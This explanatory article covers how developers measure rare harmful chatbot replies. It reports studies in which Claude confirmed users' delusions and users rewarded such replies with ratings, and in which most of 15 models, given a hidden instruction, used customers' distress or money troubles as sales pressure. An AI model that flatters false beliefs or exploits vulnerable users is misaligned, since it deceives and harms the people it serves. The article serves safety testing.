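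OpenAI published scores on more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm, which it chose because models were likely to fail on them. The new GPT-5 model gave satisfactory replies in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the previous version. Because of how the conversations were chosen, the 9% failure rate is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use. Clinicians who rated the replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

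### What Claude's users rated highly

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how often a deployed chatbot gives potentially harmful replies and how users rate them. The study used an automated system to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025 by whether they could lead people to believe false things, adopt moral judgments that were not their own or act against their values. The paper calls this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what a person believed or did afterward.

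A severe risk of false beliefs, such as Claude confirming a user's delusion about a plot, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the figure was one in 2,100 for moral judgments and one in 6,000 for actions. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and the risk generally rose with vulnerability.

The rates varied widely by subject. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of use. A new version of Claude that gave worse relationship advice could therefore look safer overall if it also attracted more programmers.

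Sharma and colleagues also classified more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received thumbs-up more often than average, consistently across subjects. The rate fell below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's advice or adopted its moral judgments in ways they regretted. But it stayed above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs.

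This is the best evidence here that real ratings can reward potentially harmful replies, as the simulation assumed. It is not proof, because the researchers could not see how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. People who ask for reassurance may rate more generously. The ratings also applied to whole conversations rather than individual replies, and people who rate conversations may not be typical users.

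Asking people to rate a conversation a week later might reduce the problem when the chatbot gives advice they come to regret. It would help much less when the user still believes in the plot.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would pass this preference on to a chatbot. They wrote 360 prompts that invited harmful replies, generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers to select among them. The selected replies were about as likely to be disempowering as replies picked at random. This result is better than raw user ratings would suggest, but a developer could not rely on such a reward model to remove the behavior.

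### Testing for one bad conversation in 10,000

In the invented example, reporting ratings separately for each group would show a change hidden by the overall average. The vulnerable users' average would rise from 0.5 to 1, while everyone else's would not change. But the rise alone would look like good news about a group the developer wanted to help, so someone also has to read a sample of the replies.

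Developers can compare groups without building a file on which real users are vulnerable. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models with pairs of customer messages that differed by one sentence. In one pair, the customer wrote that money was extremely tight or that it was not an issue. The researchers first recorded which of two options each model recommended, then gave it a hidden instruction to promote the other option. They measured how often its replies used the customer's situation as pressure:

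targeting = (vulnerable, with instruction − vulnerable, without) − (control, with instruction − control, without)

Suppose the instruction raises the rate from 2% to 12% for customers short of money and from 2% to 5% for the other customers, who are the control group. Targeting is then 10 − 3, or 7 percentage points. Subtracting the control group's increase removes the part of the effect unrelated to vulnerability.

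Twelve of the 15 models used customers' distress or money troubles to promote the hidden goal. Across the nine open models, a direct instruction produced a targeting effect of 6.7 points for distress and 10.4 points for money troubles. Customers who said they knew little about the subject faced slightly less of this pressure than those who said they knew a lot. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol almost never promoted the goal, so this behavior is not inevitable. The models were following an instruction, not being trained on ratings, but the results show that many of them can already turn a personal disclosure into a sales argument. Researchers could use the same paired messages to test a chatbot before and after training on user ratings.

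Testers also need enough conversations. If a failure occurs with probability *p*, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* independent conversations is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For a failure rate of one in 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 conversations has only a 63% chance of including a failure.

| Goal, at a rate of 1 in 10,000 | Conversations needed |
|---|---|
| A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure | 30,000 |
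| An estimate accurate to within about 20% | 960,000 |
| An 80% chance of detecting that a new version has doubled the rate | 235,000 from each version |

These numbers assume that reviewers recognize every failure and never flag a harmless conversation. An automated judge would have the same base-rate problem as a classifier for rare posts. If it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000, finding the three failures in a sample of 30,000 would mean reading about 33 flagged conversations, about 30 of them harmless. That is still manageable, unlike reading 960,000 conversations without a judge.

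Deliberately sampling rare contexts requires far fewer conversations. Suppose the chatbot fails only when users describe a certain kind of crisis, which happens in one conversation in 1,000, and that it fails in 10% of those conversations. The overall failure rate is still one in 10,000, but testers who sample 29 conversations from that context have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. They can then estimate the overall rate by multiplying the failure rate in each context by that context's share of all conversations and adding the results.

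Targeted sampling works only if testers know which contexts to sample and can find them. Jiang and colleagues trained programs to recognize replies that exploited a customer's situation, but the programs were less reliable when the customer mentioned a kind of vulnerability missing from the training examples. A random sample is still useful for finding problems nobody anticipated.

Developers who train on ratings can also check the conversations they used for training. These contain the cues the chatbot could have learned to exploit and the ratings that rewarded it for doing so. Williams and colleagues found that model judges could detect the openly harmful replies in such conversations, even though public tests missed the problem. Outside testers normally can't do this check because they don't have the conversations.
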